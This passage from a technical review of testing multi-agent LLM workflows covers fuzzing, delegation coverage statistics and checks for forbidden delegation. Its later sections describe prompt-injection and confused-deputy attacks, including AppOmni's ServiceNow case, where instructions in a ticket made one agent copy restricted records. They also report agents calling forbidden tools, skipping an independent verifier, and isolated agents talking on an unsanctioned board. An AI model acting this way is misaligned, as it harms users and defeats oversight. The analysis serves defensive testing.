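3. If the workflow uses free order, try a randomly chosen starting order.
4. Run the workflow and check whether the run covered a new behavior or a new legal sequence.
5. Adjust the seed's weight `w` by a fixed step `δ`, within set limits.

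The adjustment depends only on whether total coverage went up:

`w ← min(w + δ, w_max)` if coverage increased; otherwise `w ← max(w − δ, w_min)`

FLARE adjusts the weights of the different kinds of change in the same way, so it tries the successful ones more often.

The paper's introduction says that FLARE also varies the user's input, but the method section says that the task stays the same during variation because a new task could make the specification wrong. For example, if the topic of a video changed halfway through testing, FLARE could no longer check whether the script was correct. All the variety in the tasks therefore comes from the initial seeds.

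This makes FLARE very different from a generator that writes a message for a chosen edge. Suppose a tester applied it to the airline workflow with the seed "I'd like to change my seat." A higher temperature or another model might occasionally make triage send this customer to the FAQ agent, but that would be a mistake by triage. A question about baggage would normally reach the FAQ agent, but FLARE would try one only if an initial seed contained it. A request that the FAQ agent must hand back would be even less likely to turn up by chance.

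A sequence that FLARE reaches may also depend on the changed settings. If the workflow completes a sequence only after FLARE switches one agent to another model family, the developer still doesn't know whether the workflow would complete it with the model actually in use.

FLARE's feedback is also coarse because it counts a sequence only as a whole. A run that makes two of three transitions gets no credit for them, whereas a traditional fuzzer can keep an input that gets past one check and build on it. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in tools that fuzz C and C++ libraries, which don't identify what is blocking a stalled search. Its system finds the blocking branch and writes new test code to get past it. A fuzzer for delegation could similarly find the agent that failed to pass the task on and change the input at that point, which is close to what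 a targeted generator does with its trace.

### Where the coverage advantage comes from

Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 AutoGen applications of 80 to 550 lines of code each. Fifteen were GitHub projects chosen by number of stars, and the other was an official example. No earlier tool looked for the same kinds of failure, so they compared FLARE with three fuzzers built for other purposes.

| Tool | What it varies | Average coverage of legal sequences |
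|---|---|---|
| FLARE | agents' models and temperatures, and their starting order | 96.9% |
| Frelatage | structured inputs to Python programs | 87.4% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | the user's message | 84.4% |
| PythonFuzz | the raw bytes of the input | 71.9% |

On nine of the 16 applications, all four tools covered every legal sequence, so PythonFuzz, which scrambles the input without regard to its meaning, did as well as FLARE. Almost every score is 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests that many of the applications have only one or two legal sequences. If a workflow has one legal sequence and runs in a fixed order, a single normal run covers it.

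LLM-Fuzzer matched FLARE on 14 of the 16 applications. The gap in their average coverage comes entirely from the other two, a chess simulation and an application that explains images, where FLARE scored 100% and LLM-Fuzzer scored zero. With only 16 applications, each one accounts for 6.25 percentage points of the average. The chess simulation is FLARE's clearest success, since all three other tools scored zero there. The researchers credit FLARE's handling of turn-taking, which let the game end properly.

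Frelatage's average is harder to compare because it leaves out at least one application that the tool couldn't run. Its results also include a zero for an application that deadlocked. Frelatage stopped that run before the logs were saved, so nobody knows which agents had acted.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fuzzing, because Hui and colleagues didn't run FLARE's seeds without variation or with equal weights throughout. A handful of sensible tasks might have covered nearly as much without variation or unequal weights.

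The two tools differ even less on FLARE's other measure, coverage of what each agent does, with FLARE at 91.4% and LLM-Fuzzer at 90.1%. The list of behaviors includes three kinds of misbehavior (producing nothing for three turns, carrying on after the task is finished, and drifting away from the assigned job), so a workflow that never misbehaves can't get a full score. Both tools reached 100% on the other behaviors. Once FLARE has covered the normal behaviors and the legal sequences, only new misbehavior can raise a seed's weight. That could help it find failures, but it won't lead to more delegation sequences.

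FLARE's 96.9% counts whole sequences in small AutoGen applications, while the 76% that Kahani and Bagherzadeh reached counts single delegation edges in workflows built with OpenAI's library, so the higher figure does not show that FLARE performs better. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding whether a set of agent tests is adequate, which makes such comparisons difficult. In their later paper, Kahani and Bagherzadeh leave support for AutoGen to future work, so there are no results for both methods on the same workflows.

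### A model writes the list and judges the matches

Sequence coverage is a simple fraction:

`coverage = legal sequences that some run matched / legal sequences on the list`

FLARE uses a language model both to list the possible sequences and to count the ones covered, whereas Kahani and Bagherzadeh use ordinary code for both. As with edges in an extracted graph, a sequence missing from the list makes coverage look better than it is, and an impossible one makes 100% coverage unreachable. In FLARE, both kinds of error depend on the model's judgment.

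FLARE first compares the order of the agents in a run directly with the list of legal sequences. If this comparison is inconclusive, it applies looser rules, such as merging consecutive turns by the same agent and reordering independent steps, and uses a model to decide whether the result matches.

The reordering rule could cause a problem for ShortsMaker in free order by letting a single run match both legal sequences. The sequences differ only in whether the voice actor or the graphic designer goes first, and those steps don't depend on each other. The paper doesn't specify any limit on the rule that would prevent the double match.

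Two of the researchers independently reviewed the 16 specifications by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Each specification has four parts, and they judged 61 of the 64 parts to be correct. The two reviewers agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement.

All three errors involved AutoGen's free-discussion mode. Three is a small number, but the order of the agents is hardest to infer in this mode, where a workflow can have several legal sequences.

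The check also covered only the specifications. A separate agent writes the list of legal sequences, and the paper reports no human check of that list or of the model's decisions about which runs matched it. So the 61 correct parts support FLARE's specifications, but they don't show that the 96.9% coverage figure is accurate.

FLARE normally uses GPT-4.1 for its own analysis. A second experiment repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3 Pro, which gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. The paper's table shows sequence coverage falling from 96.9% to 90.6%, but its text gives 83.75% for the Gemini run and describes coverage as stable or slightly better. The figures in the text are close to the table's values for statement and branch coverage, so they are probably mislabeled.

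If the table is right, FLARE's score fell 6.3 points when its model was changed, which is about two-thirds of its lead over Frelatage. The applications may have behaved differently in the second evaluation, or Gemini may have listed more sequences or judged the matches more strictly. The published figures don't show which of these explains the drop.

### What the 56 failures were

FLARE reported 61 failures, of which five were crashes. The other 56 were cases in which the program kept running but did something wrong:

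| Kind of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| An agent did its task wrongly or not at all | 25 |
| An agent misused a tool, left it out or couldn't recover from its failure | 16 |
| The run ended too early or didn't end when it should have | 11 |
| An agent acted out of order | 4 |

Most of these have little to do with delegation. In one case, an agent told to analyze property listings in Rome analyzed listings in Milan instead.

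The four ordering failures are the most closely related to delegation, and all four occurred in applications where FLARE had covered every legal sequence. Covering every legal sequence doesn't rule out illegal ones. FLARE found these failures by comparing the logs with the specification, which is a separate step from measuring coverage.

In ShortsMaker, the director agent has to act twice in a row, once to make the video and once to end the run. But the developer chose a communication mode that stops any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the workflow got stuck in a loop. FLARE found the fault, yet all four tools scored 100% for sequence coverage on this application.

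The other tools can't check whether an agent's answer is right, so they reported only crashes, between two and six each. This makes the comparison of failures one-sided. LLM-Fuzzer's runs may have contained many of the same failures, and FLARE might have found them in LLM-Fuzzer's logs. The results show that comparing runs with a specification finds faults that crash detection misses, but not that FLARE's variations caused more faults to appear.

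It is also unclear how many of the 56 reported violations are real. One model looks for violations in the logs, another reviews its findings, and the two exchange arguments until they agree or reach the round limit. Hui and colleagues don't report a human check of the final list. With Gemini, the number rose from 56 to 67, which they attribute to better reasoning, but more false alarms would also raise the number.

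The models that look for failures also work from a shortened log. It contains the order of the agents and their tool calls, but only sentences from the beginning, middle and end of what each agent wrote. If a handoff turned a firm requirement into a caveat elsewhere in a long message, the log might omit the evidence.

### Varying the message without losing the expected result

FLARE keeps the task fixed so that its specification stays valid, but changes that preserve the task's meaning also keep it valid. *Testing and Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems for Robust Code Generation* (2025) had already used such changes to fuzz multi-agent code generators, so FLARE's claim to be the first automated testing method for multi-agent systems seems too strong.

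Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, go further and also change what the user asks for. Their fuzzer, U-Fuzz, tests whether agents make correct use of stored memories. Whenever it changes a question, it also works out what the new result should be and checks that the change is valid before running it. It makes three kinds of change to questions, and a tester could adapt them to delegation. Starting from "I'd like to change my seat," they might look like this:

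| Kind of change | New message | Expected route |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Could you move me to a different seat?" | triage → seat-booking |
| Different target | "How big can my bag be?" | triage → FAQ |
| A request that the workflow has no information about | "What meals do you serve on board?" | triage → FAQ → triage |

Each message has its own expected route, so a tester could vary the request widely and still recognize a wrong delegation. U-Fuzz also keeps a list of the changes it hasn't tried yet and tries them before it produces extra variants. A search with such a list would depend less on luck than FLARE's does.

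Meng and colleagues also found that broad coverage wasn't enough to find failures, and that new patterns of retrieval among memories the search had already reached mattered too. Something similar may be true of delegation, because two runs can follow the same sequence of agents but pass on different information. A fuzzer that rewards only new sequences would lower the weight of the second run's seed, even if that run had dropped a customer's confirmation number.

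Another option is to fuzz the messages between agents. *ToFu* (2026), which presents a fuzzer for tool calls, suggests, as future work, building a test harness around the graph of agents and varying both their messages to each other and the tool calls each agent can make. In the airline workflow, a tester could start with the FAQ agent and vary the conversation that triage would have passed to it, without first finding an opening message that reaches it. This shortcut has the same limitation as scripting the first handoff.

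## How many runs does it take to trust a coverage result?

A coverage report marks each delegation edge as covered or not covered, often after very few runs. But a live model may take an edge on one run and not on the next, even when given the same message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* compares tests that vary in this way to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on another with no change to the program.

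A run on a given message takes the edge with some probability `p`. One successful run shows that `p` isn't zero, and a few failed runs suggest that it isn't very high, but neither gives its value.

Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same output on every run. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), hardware effects such as GPU concurrency can still change the output, and GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that output can also depend on how the provider batches requests.

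A total can stay steady across runs while the individual results change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed for ten of the requirements. A workflow's delegation coverage could likewise stay at 75% while the set of covered edges changes.

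### Seeing an edge at least once

If the runs are independent, the chance that `n` runs all miss the edge is `(1 − p)^n`. To see the edge at least once with confidence `1 − δ`, a tester needs enough runs to bring that chance down to `δ`:

`(1 − p)^n ≤ δ`

Taking logarithms and dividing by `ln(1 − p)`, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of runs:

`n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)`

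For 95% confidence, `δ` is 0.05. If a message triggers the edge 10% of the time, the formula gives 28.4, so the tester needs 29 runs.

| Chance of taking the edge on each run | Runs needed for 95% confidence of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Solving the same inequality for `p` shows that if `n` runs all miss the edge, the highest value of `p` still compatible with that result is `1 − δ^(1/n)`. For five runs this is about 45%, so a message that triggers the edge almost half the time could still miss it five times in a row. The limit falls to 26% after ten misses and 3% after 100.

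These formulas don't apply directly to Kahani and Bagherzadeh's generator, which makes up to five attempts but rewrites the message after each failure. Each new message has its own `p`, and its wording depends on what happened before, so the attempts are neither identical nor independent. After five failures, the tester has one failed run for each of five messages. A single failed run is compatible with a `p` as high as 95%, so any of those messages might work on a second try.

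The researchers ran each evaluation only once, so their result of 31 covered edges out of 41 could easily have been a few edges higher or lower on another run.

### Longer paths

On a path with several delegations, the chances multiply. Suppose a path has three delegations, and each agent makes the right one 70% of the time once it has received the conversation. The whole path then happens in about 34% of runs (`0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7`).

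| Chance at each of three hops | Chance of the whole path on each run | Chance of seeing it within five runs | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 88% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 13% | 110 |

A single hop with a 0.3 chance would need only nine runs. Five attempts are therefore reasonable for a direct handoff but may be far too few for a target three hops away.

*ARIA* (2026), which describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems, reports a similar pattern. The researchers ran six scenarios five times each under identical conditions. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same outcome every time, while outcomes varied more in those with more than seven. Six scenarios are very few, and none involved delegation, but the result fits the idea that each extra choice gives an agent another chance to make a mistake.

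A tester can also measure each hop separately by scripting the earlier ones. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) does something similar for tests of graphical interfaces. Because rerunning a whole test many times is slow, it estimates the test's consistency from how reliably each agent does its own part. With 30 runs for each hop that has a 0.3 chance of happening, a tester would see each delegation about nine times and could estimate the chance of the whole path without waiting for it to occur. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the scripted conversations match real ones.

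### Why an edge stays unwitnessed

More runs help cover an edge only if the model sometimes chooses it and neither the code nor the test setup blocks it.

The trace should first show whether the sending agent ran at all. If it didn't, the run failed on an earlier hop and provides no information about this edge. If only four of 20 runs reach the sending agent and none of the four takes the edge, the probability of the agent taking it when it runs could still be as high as 53%. Counting all 20 runs as failed attempts would wrongly lower that limit to 14%.

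Next, the tester should check whether the model had the handoff tool in its list. If it never did, the model could not have taken that edge under the tested settings. The developer may have switched the tool off permanently, or it may be available only for certain customers, in which case the test needs a different customer record.

If the tool was available, the tester can script the delegation, once in the test setup and once in a safe copy of the original program:

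| Scripted delegation in the test setup | In the original program | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The live model rarely chooses the edge |
| Fails | Works | The test setup blocks the edge |
| Fails | Fails | The code can't carry out the delegation |
| Works | Fails | The test setup hides a fault in the program |

The handoff-like objects that Kahani and Bagherzadeh's test harness couldn't call probably belong in the second row. They caused missed tool calls, but a test setup could block a delegation edge the same way.

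Runs that crash or reach a turn limit before the agent chooses whether to delegate also need a separate count. In the repeated scenarios from *ARIA*, most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error before reaching a verdict, while the runs that reached one agreed with one another. If a tester counts these failed runs as decisions not to delegate, a problem with the test setup can be mistaken for a model's tendency not to delegate.

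Failed runs can't prove that an edge is impossible. A model that takes an edge 1% of the time can still fail to take it 299 times in a row, so the proof has to come from the code.

### Messages that work only once

A message that succeeds once can fail on the next run. Suppose every message that a generator writes has a 20% chance of triggering the edge. In five attempts, the generator has a 67% chance of at least one success. If one succeeds, it saves that message and marks the edge as covered, but the message will fail on about four out of five replays.

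Even reliable messages produce an unreliable suite if there are many of them. If each of 31 saved messages works 90% of the time, and the results are independent, the suite will cover an average of about 28 edges per rerun, but all 31 in only about 4% of reruns.

One remedy is to replay each message before saving it. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) describes a precedent from ordinary software, in which Alshahwan and colleagues ran each generated test five times before showing it to developers. Wu and colleagues similarly required chains of tools to succeed five times in a row.

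The number of successes required makes a big difference:

| Message's chance of working on each run | Chance of five successes in five replays | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 92% |
| 70% | 17% | 53% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring a message to work in all five runs rejects nearly all the poor messages, but it also rejects two in five of those that work 90% of the time. Requiring four out of five seems better for most delegation tests, because a generator that keeps rejecting good messages wastes runs. The report should give the result as a fraction, such as "4 of 5 runs", so that readers can tell whether an edge works reliably or was covered by chance.

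### Statistical verdicts

For important edges, a tester may want a more formal rule. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a framework that runs the same agent test many times and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

The tester first sets the lowest acceptable success rate. After `n` runs with an observed success rate of `p̂`, the framework calculates a range of plausible values for the true rate, called a Wilson interval:

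`(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

For 95% confidence, `z` is 1.96. The test passes if the whole range is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole range is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive.

In one of Bhardwaj's examples, the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the range starts at 79%, and after 100 it starts at 83%, so both results are inconclusive. The test passes only after about 200 runs. If a tester required a delegation edge to work 80% of the time, it would take 16 runs to pass even if every run succeeded.

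The framework also compares a changed agent with its earlier version. It reports a regression only if the drop in the success rate is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The paper's usual settings allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a drop of the chosen size. If 41 edges were each tested separately at that 5% rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%, assuming the tests are independent. Bhardwaj therefore applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests.

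To save money, the framework can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the airline wants to know whether triage still sends a baggage question to the FAQ agent 90% of the time or whether the rate has fallen to 80%. After each run, a sequential test updates a running score:

- a success adds `ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12`
- a failure adds `ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.69`

With the error rates above, the test passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass, and five straight failures are enough to fail. Each failure cancels about six successes. Bhardwaj calculates that an agent that still succeeds 90% of the time would need about 52 runs on average.

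In the experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of a fixed 100 and cut the average cost of a check by 78%, from $0.287 to $0.064. But the agents passed every time, which is probably why every check stopped after exactly 22 runs. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more. The runs were also very short, averaging roughly 100 to 560 tokens depending on the model, so a workflow with several delegations would cost more to test.

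Besides comparing success rates, the framework can turn each trace into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, covering things like tool use, length, errors and cost, and test whether the averages have changed. Bhardwaj reports a detection power of 86% for this method and zero for pass/fail testing. But the success rate never dropped in the experiments, so there was no drop for pass/fail testing to detect. The experiments also included no deliberate regressions, so the 86% is the share of comparisons in which the fingerprints differed, not the share of known faults detected. For the same reason, the experiments don't show how often the framework misses a real regression. The paper's text also gives 79% and 80% where its table gives 86%.

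Bhardwaj also claims a 100% saving for the full system, which reuses stored traces instead of making new runs. This works for measuring coverage, since a tester can search old traces for delegation edges at no extra model cost. But old traces can't show how a changed agent behaves, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting regressions requires running the new version.

AgentAssay measures coverage in five ways:

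| Kind of coverage | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Tool | the share of available tools that the tests called |
| Decision path | the share of possible sequences of actions and tool calls that occurred |
| State | how many different situations the agent reached, with less credit for each additional one |
| Boundary | the share of extreme argument values that the tests tried |
| Model | the share of supported models that the tests used |

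None of these counts delegation edges, and Bhardwaj leaves the testing of multi-agent systems to future work. Decision-path coverage could still be useful where no complete list of delegations exists, as with sub-agents that a model creates at run time. It estimates the total number of paths from how often the known ones occurred:

`estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)`

Here `d` is the number of different paths seen, `f₁` is the number seen exactly once, and `f₂` is the number seen exactly twice. If a tester has seen 12 delegation paths, four of them once and two of them twice, the estimated total is 16 and the estimated coverage is 75%. Many paths seen only once suggest that others remain undiscovered.

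All these calculations assume that runs are independent and that the system stays the same throughout. Bhardwaj warns that some providers cache responses to identical inputs, which would make 29 runs less informative than they appear. A provider may also update a model partway through a test.

### When to rerun the suite

A coverage result applies to the model and prompts that produced it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested how much instructions matter by making copies of their workflows with one change each. Clearing one agent's instructions changed the observed tool calls, delegations or restricted-access events in 36 of 47 copies, and swapping two agents' instructions did so in 43 of 47. Some of these differences may be due to chance, although the researchers ran each test three times and used the majority result. Both changes are much bigger than a typical edit, but neither alters the delegation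 graph, so a developer who compares only the old and new graphs would miss them.

A sensible minimum depends on what changed:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The model used by all agents | the whole suite |
| One agent's model, instructions or tools | every test whose path includes that agent |
| The description of an agent that receives delegations | tests of every agent that can delegate to it |
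| A new agent or delegation edge | tests of every agent that can now choose it |
| Code that carries out delegations | all scripted tests, then live tests of the affected edges |

In the airline workflow, a new description for the FAQ agent could affect both edges out of triage, because triage might start sending seat-change requests to the FAQ agent. Testing only the edge from triage to FAQ would miss this.

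A provider can update the model behind an existing name without any edit by the developer. Using a fixed version avoids this, if the provider offers one. Otherwise, the team should rerun the live tests on a schedule. Traces from the old version can serve as the baseline, so only the current version needs new runs.

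## How do you test for delegation that nobody declared?

Delegation edge coverage counts only the delegations that a workflow declares. The largest workflow that Kahani and Bagherzadeh studied, `octagon_vc_agents`, has 12 agents and 11 declared delegation edges. Twelve agents form 132 ordered pairs, so 121 pairs are undeclared, and a coverage report omits all of them. The ten workflows together have 231 undeclared pairs and 41 declared edges.

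Most undeclared pairs are harmless. OpenAI's library gives each model only the handoffs on its agent's list, so the airline's FAQ agent can't hand a customer directly to the seat-booking agent. Unwanted delegation becomes possible if somebody adds an edge by mistake, if agents can look each other up, if a model can create new agents, or if agents share a channel that the developer overlooked.

A mistaken edge is the simplest of these cases, but an extracted graph can hide it. The extractor cannot distinguish a mistaken edge from an intended one, so it turns the mistake into another obligation. The generator then writes a message for that edge, and if the model delegates along it, the test passes. To catch the mistake, a tester needs a separate, human-written list of the delegations that should be possible. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's coordination graph has no place for such a list. It includes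 forbidden agent-tool pairs, in `E_restrict`, but no forbidden pairs of agents.

In their later study, Kahani and Bagherzadeh added a spurious delegation edge to copies of their workflows and checked whether existing tests caught it. None of the original obligations covers such an edge, so the researchers ran the same tests on the original and the copy and compared the outcomes and the order of steps. A suite modeled on a developer's quick checks caught 55% of the 112 detectable additions, and one modeled on end-to-end task tests caught 49%. A suite with a test for every original obligation caught all 112, but the researchers had counted an addition as detectable only if one of those tests could expose it.

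Comparing the extracted graph with the approved list would take less compute because it requires no model calls, and it finds every added edge that the extractor can detect.

### Tempting an agent to use a forbidden tool

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested whether agents would call forbidden tools. This is their closest evidence on forbidden delegations, which they didn't test directly. For each tool an agent was forbidden to use, their generator wrote up to five messages meant to get the agent to call it. If the agent did, a stub recorded the call and returned a refusal.

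The agents attempted the forbidden call for 23 of the 248 restricted pairs:

| Workflow | Restricted pairs | Pairs violated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `social_media_agent_system` | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| `ydmitry_deep_research` | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| `value_investment` | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| `oai_financial_research` | 42 | 7 | 17% |
| `autopitch` | 36 | 3 | 8% |
| `octagon_vc_agents` | 132 | 6 | 5% |
| The other four workflows | 20 | 0 | 0% |

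More than half of the pairs come from `octagon_vc_agents`, and excluding it raises the overall rate from 9% to 15%. The researchers suggest that having a coordinator send work to separate specialists may limit each specialist's access to the others' tools, but they caution that they ran the experiment only once.

In some violations, an agent did work that should have been delegated to another agent. In `oai_financial_research`, a planner is supposed to act before a separate verifier. When a message asked for one complete answer with verification included, the planner sometimes called verifier-like capabilities itself. No agent delegated to the wrong recipient, but the run skipped the delegation to the verifier and so lost an independent check. The final answer could still look complete, and might even include a claim that it had been verified.

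Similarly, when asked for sources right away, the orchestrator in `ydmitry_deep_research` called a source-gathering tool instead of delegating to the search specialist. That shortcut may be harmless if the specialist would have called the same tool. But if an edge leads to a reviewer or an approval step, the tester should check that no run gets the result without using that edge.

It is unclear whether these violations could happen in the original programs. A model normally calls only the tools it is offered, so the test setup must have offered the forbidden ones. In the later study, the setup makes every tool available and uses a guard to block the restricted pairs. But the extractor seems to treat every pair that isn't allowed as restricted, so many of the "forbidden" tools may be ones the developer never gave to that agent. In that case, the 23 violations show what these agents would try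 if a later edit gave them the tool. This is useful to know before such an edit, but it doesn't mean 23 restrictions are broken today.

The count also leaves out at least one violation. The airline workflow scored 0 out of 4, but one message meant to make the seat-booking agent call `faq_lookup_tool` led the triage agent to call it instead. The triage agent isn't allowed to use that tool either, and that pair of agent and tool has its own obligation. The researchers counted only calls by the agent each message targeted, so they list this one separately as "off-target". Under their own coverage formula, evidence from any test in the suite counts, so the total would be at least 24 pairs in seven workflows.

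### One criterion with two meanings

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's definition of restricted-tool coverage requires evidence of a restriction at work, such as a refusal or an attempted call. In their example, a message tempts the triage agent to change a seat itself, and the trace should show that something blocked, refused or redirected the attempt.

The experiment, however, counts only attempted calls. If triage refuses, its response meets the definition but scores zero. The same may be true if triage correctly hands the customer to the seat-booking agent.

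The researchers acknowledge that a lower measured score is better, but they define full structural coverage as meeting all four of their criteria. If a team used the measured score for the restricted-tool criterion, a workflow whose agents resist every message would score 0% and could never reach full coverage, while one whose agents attempt every forbidden call would score 100%. A team with a coverage target would then have a reason to prefer the worse workflow.

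A score of zero also combines runs that tested the agent with runs that didn't:

| What happened in the run | What the run tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The target agent never ran | nothing about this pair | unknown |
| The agent ran but didn't try the tool | the model's choice | the model resisted |
| The agent called the tool and the code blocked it | the model's choice and the block | the model failed, the block held |
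| The agent called the tool and the call succeeded | the model's choice and the block | both failed |

At least some of the airline's zeros seem to belong in the first row. The researchers explain that requests to change a seat tended to go to the seat-booking agent, which is allowed to call `update_seat`, rather than leading the FAQ agent to call it. If the FAQ agent never ran, the test doesn't show how it would handle such a request. Starting the test at the FAQ agent would avoid this problem. Even then, a handful of messages that cause no violation would be weak evidence that no message can.

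A clearer report would give both the number of restricted pairs the tests probed and the number of those the agents violated. The harness code that blocks forbidden calls needs its own test, because a live model may never try one. A tester can script a forbidden call and check that the code rejects it. The later study's safety criterion counts only forbidden calls that succeed, not failed attempts.

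### The confused deputy

A workflow can do something forbidden even if every agent uses only its own tools, because an agent with few permissions can get a more powerful one to act for it. This has long been known in computer security as the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the deputy as a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on another party's behalf.

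In the paper's multi-agent example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request written by an outsider. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent but doesn't tell it that the user only authorized reading. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment service accepts the request. The service can check which agent is calling, but it can't detect that the request originated in an email.

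In ordinary software, fixed code determines whether the program acts, and an attacker usually makes an explicit request to it. In an agent workflow, a model makes that decision, and its choice can change with the wording of its input. An attacker's request can also arrive inside a document the agent was only supposed to read. By then, authority may have passed through several people, agents and services, so it can be hard to tell who authorized what.

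*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a condition that a program could check. If `R` is the set of permitted accesses, a confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a resource and:

`(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R`

For example, an employee who can't open the salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to it for administrative work, and answers using its own permissions instead of the employee's.

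The condition compares the agent with the user, so testing a handoff means checking whether the customer is entitled to the result. A customer may change her own seat through any number of handoffs, but not another passenger's. A rule that no agent may delegate to another with more tools would wrongly fail the airline workflow, because triage has no tools and its whole job is to pass customers to agents that do.

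Permissions for agent-tool pairs can't distinguish the two changes, because both use `update_seat` and differ only in the confirmation number. In the demonstration, `update_seat` checks only that a flight number is on record. A test for a confused deputy would have to give the seat-booking agent another passenger's confirmation number and check that the call fails.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that lacks a permission might also configure and launch a new agent that has it, then delegate the forbidden action to the new agent.

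### Delegation through agent discovery

Agents on Now Assist, an AI platform from the business software company ServiceNow, can find each other without a declared workflow. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches for another agent that can help.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how this feature could create a confused deputy. Two agents can use it to work together if they run on a model that supports discovery, belong to the same team and are marked "discoverable". All three conditions held by default. Publishing an agent made it discoverable and automatically put it in a team with the other agents on the same channel. An administrator could therefore create new delegation edges just by publishing an agent, often without realizing it.

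In AppOmni's test, one agent categorized support tickets and another could read and edit records. A user who was only allowed to create tickets put instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator had the first agent process that ticket, the second agent also ran and copied the contents of a ticket the user couldn't read into the user's own ticket. The platform's protection against injected instructions was on throughout.

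The second agent could do this because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who started the interaction, in this case the administrator. The formal condition above wouldn't flag the result, because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. The person who had written the text didn't have access, so a test also has to consider whose instructions the agents followed.

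AppOmni's main fix is to put agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that a particular task needs. Twelve discoverable agents have 132 possible delegations in a single team, but 36 when split into three teams of four. An agent could still follow instructions hidden in a ticket, but it could recruit only the agents on its own team. AppOmni also recommends requiring a person's approval before a tool changes records or sends email. One system setting can override this by letting all of an agent's tools run without approval if any of them does. It is off by default and should stay off.

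ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, also attributes the result to default settings, not a bug (The Hacker News, 2025). The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, classifies the work as risk research rather than an incident, so the finding isn't evidence that anyone had used the method against a real company. AppOmni had a commercial interest in the problem, since it announced a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents that month, but it describes the settings specifically enough for customers to check them.

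For a platform like this, an extractor should treat every pair of discoverable agents on a team as two delegation edges, one in each direction. A tester can compare these edges with the approved list before running anything. For a live test, the tester could then put a harmless instruction in a ticket, have a privileged account process it, and check the trace for any agent the task didn't need.

A list of teams still leaves out channels that nobody set up for delegation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the research organization METR published that August. To find such channels, a tester has to check shared files, caches and network access as well as delegation tools.

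### Sub-agents that exist only during a run

Some workflows have no fixed graph to compare with an approved list, because a model creates sub-agents during the run, as in Anthropic's library.

How often this happens depends on the program as well as the model. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, starts a sub-agent only when the user explicitly asks for one. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer "proactive" mode that removes this requirement and lets Codex delegate whenever a task seems suitable. Turning on this mode doesn't change any agent or tool, but it could cause delegations that earlier tests never produced.

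*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often models delegate without being asked. The researchers gave agents five review tasks, each with 100 to 519 files to check: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. The prompts neither required nor prohibited sub-agents.

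| Model | Program that ran it | Runs with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 61 of 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 53 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 45 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 44 of 100 |
| Grok-4.6 | Grok Build | 5 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0 of 100 |
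| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | Codex | 0 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity | 0 of 40 |

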